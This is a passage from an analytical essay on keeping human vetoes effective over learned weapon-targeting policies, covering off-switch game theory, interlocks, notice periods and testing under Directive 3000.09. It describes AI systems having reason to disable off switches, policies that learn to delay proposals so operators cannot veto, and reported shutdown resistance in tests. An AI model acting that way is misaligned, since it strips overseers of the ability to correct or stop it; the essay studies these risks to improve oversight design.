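Waiting helps only with the first two operators. The last one resembles the operator in the training example, who vetoes with a fixed probability whatever the target is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that models the human this way never gains from waiting. To gain, the robot has to treat a veto as evidence that it was wrong, and the human has to be fairly good at deciding. The more confident the robot is, the better the human has to be.

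The game has no penalty for the time the operator takes to answer. If waiting loses a fifth of the hits, the value of consulting the operator who is right 70 percent of the time falls to 0.35, and firing at once becomes the better choice. The original model of human error is also simple, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which generalizes the result, describes such assumptions as typically unrealistic.

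Whether an AI defers to a human also depends on what each of them knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where each side sees only part of the situation, an AI can have reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. The AI always defers to a human who knows more than it does and never to one who knows less. A policy that combines six sensors while its operator watches one screen is close to the case where the human knows less. In the paper's model, giving the human more information doesn't always make the AI defer more.

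There may also be too few operators to consult. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human oversight, a decision that a base facing 30 drones would have to make every few seconds.

Some advanced language models have resisted shutdown in tests, according to research cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026).

### Keeping the stop outside the learned software

Besides training the policy, engineers can put ordinary hardware and code between it and the launcher. The policy then only generates proposals, and this simpler layer controls whether each one may go ahead.

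| Device | What it guarantees if it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Firing inhibit | No launch while it is set | Somebody has to set it in time, and it can't recall a missile |
| Limits on area and time | No engagement outside them | The wrong target inside them, or a false position |
| Limits on target type | No engagement of an excluded label | The wrong label |
| Minimum notice | A set number of seconds before launch | The operator overlooks the notice, or the threat arrives first |
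| Monitor with a backup | A simple controller takes over near a set limit | Errors that the monitor doesn't measure |

In Palmas's simulation, a filter took drones off the list of permitted actions once they had been destroyed or had hit something, and training became about ten times faster. The same kind of filter could remove every track labeled friendly. The policy then couldn't choose those tracks, whatever the expected reward, but an unlabeled friendly drone would stay on the list.

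These limits can't prevent a bad choice among permitted targets. Suppose a commander allows attacks on trucks in a two-kilometer square for 20 minutes. The square contains an ammunition truck and a truck full of refugees, and the recognition software correctly labels both as trucks. If the policy picks the refugees' truck, the attack still satisfies every limit. An operator who is watching could still stop it, so the limits reduce the need for a veto but don't eliminate it.

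A minimum notice period addresses the veto example. If the weapon can't launch until ten seconds after the operator has seen the proposal, the policy gains nothing by holding the proposal back until the last moment. But the fast sea-skimming missile in the earlier example leaves too little time for such a rule, so designers would need an exception for urgent threats. If a threat counted as urgent whenever less than ten seconds remained, the policy could make any threat urgent by waiting. Judging urgency by the time remaining when the radar first had a usable track would prevent this.

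Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the learned software, and DARPA reported in 2024 that they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also has conventional safety software that disengages the experimental controls if the jet exceeds set flight limits. Because safety depends on this conventional software, which engineers can check line by line, the learned software can be as complicated as its designers like.

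This works well for flying because there is usually a safe fallback, such as leveling off and giving the pilot control. A loitering munition can similarly climb and circle. An air defense battery often has no safe fallback, because holding fire could let a real missile through and letting the policy fire could hit an airliner. A monitor can also measure height and speed directly, but no instrument measures whether a target is the right one.

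### Testing software without listed states

Under Directive 3000.09, testers must look for new operating states after a weapon changes, so they need a list of the states it had before. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system".

Palmas's simulated weapons would meet this demand easily. Each one is either turning toward a target or tracking it, and is also ready, firing or recharging, which makes six combinations at most. The main rule is simply that a weapon can start firing only when it is tracking and ready.

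The policy that directs them has no such list, because drone positions vary continuously and the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. Even if testers ignored position and recorded only which of three conditions each of the 50 drones was in, there would be 3⁵⁰ combinations (about 7 × 10²³), too many to test one by one. The directive's definition is broad enough to include all of these combinations, but it can also be read as covering only the weapon's six modes, which would leave out how the policy chooses.

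The narrow reading would not cover the change in the veto example. The weapon still tracks a target, announces an engagement and fires, in the same order as before retraining, and only the time it spends in each state differs. Since a semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to time its own shots, a program office could retrain the timing without changing the weapon's class or adding to its list of states.

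Testers can still measure what a policy does over many trials. If a failure never occurs in a large number of independent trials, then with 95 percent confidence:

*highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials*

After 500 attacks without a given failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attacks without that failure. They can run that many in a simulator, but the result applies only to attacks like the simulated ones, and an enemy will look for others. After retraining the system, testers have to start the count again from zero.

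The directive also calls for analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior and for technology that relevant personnel can explain. Palmas cites a 2024 study that estimated afterward how much each input had influenced a counter-drone policy's decisions. As with recognition software, such estimates can suggest why the policy made a decision, but they don't provide a rule that someone could check.

A more promising approach is to put the learned policy inside a system whose states can all be listed. Ordinary code could define states such as "proposed", "waiting for the operator", "released" and "held", and require at least ten seconds in "waiting for the operator". Testers could then check every path and show that none leads from a proposal to a launch in less than ten seconds. They would still have to test the quality of the proposals by sampling.

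### Do learned policies fit the existing vetoes?

Palmas argues that learned software can be added to an existing command system to make recommendations that people can approve or change. The means of stopping a weapon also don't depend on what chose the target. For example, a key that disconnects a launcher works the same way whether the order to fire came from a captain, a doctrine statement or a neural network.

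A policy also normally stops learning when engineers install it, so a crew can practice with it for months without it adapting to their habits. If it commits late, testers can find this out by timing a few hundred engagements, and can then change the reward, the algorithm or the notice period. If the policy lets fewer drones through, operators also have fewer emergencies to handle at once.

This argument is weakest when the software is updated. The directive encourages frequent updates, and during a war engineers have good reason to make them every few weeks. Data from operations will include real vetoes. If engineers score those vetoes as failures, they will recreate the problem in the training example, with the actual crew instead of a simulated one.

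Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives the most general argument on the other side. Other things equal, a capable system that treats its goal as settled achieves that goal better if people are less likely to override it. The system doesn't have to attack them or disable anything. The veto can formally remain in place while nobody is ever in a position to use it, and Clark argues that this could happen even under a correctly specified benevolent goal.

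Clark's argument concerns systems that can reason about their own goals and overseers, which a network with two layers of 64 units can't do. Clark also excludes systems that are genuinely uncertain about their goals, and describes the result as an incentive rather than a prediction. In the veto example, ordinary training is enough to produce a similar outcome. The concern is therefore relevant to current software, but the problem is also easier to find and correct because the software doesn't try to hide anything.

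Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* argues that autonomous weapons are so opaque and unpredictable that it would be difficult to hold individual operators or developers accountable. The veto example fits this concern because an operator whose time to veto has dropped from ten seconds to two may miss a mistake through no fault of their own, and the engineer who retrained the policy never decided to shorten that time.

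The reply is that somebody can be made to decide. For every test engagement, a program could record the time between the first notice to the operator and the last moment when a stop would still work. An official would then have to approve any update that shortened it. The directive doesn't ask for this number. Human Rights Watch also says that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would remove the most obvious ground for demanding it. (The 2023 directive still contains that requirement.)

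How much decision time a learned policy could take from operators depends on how much they have now. Against the fast sea-skimmer detected at 20 km, an operator already has too little time to decide under written rules, so a learned policy would take little away. The operator of a loitering munition may watch a target for many minutes before approving an attack. If a learned policy chose the target and the moment of attack, and left that operator only a veto in the last few seconds of the dive, the operator would lose most of the time for judgment even though the wave-off command was unchanged.
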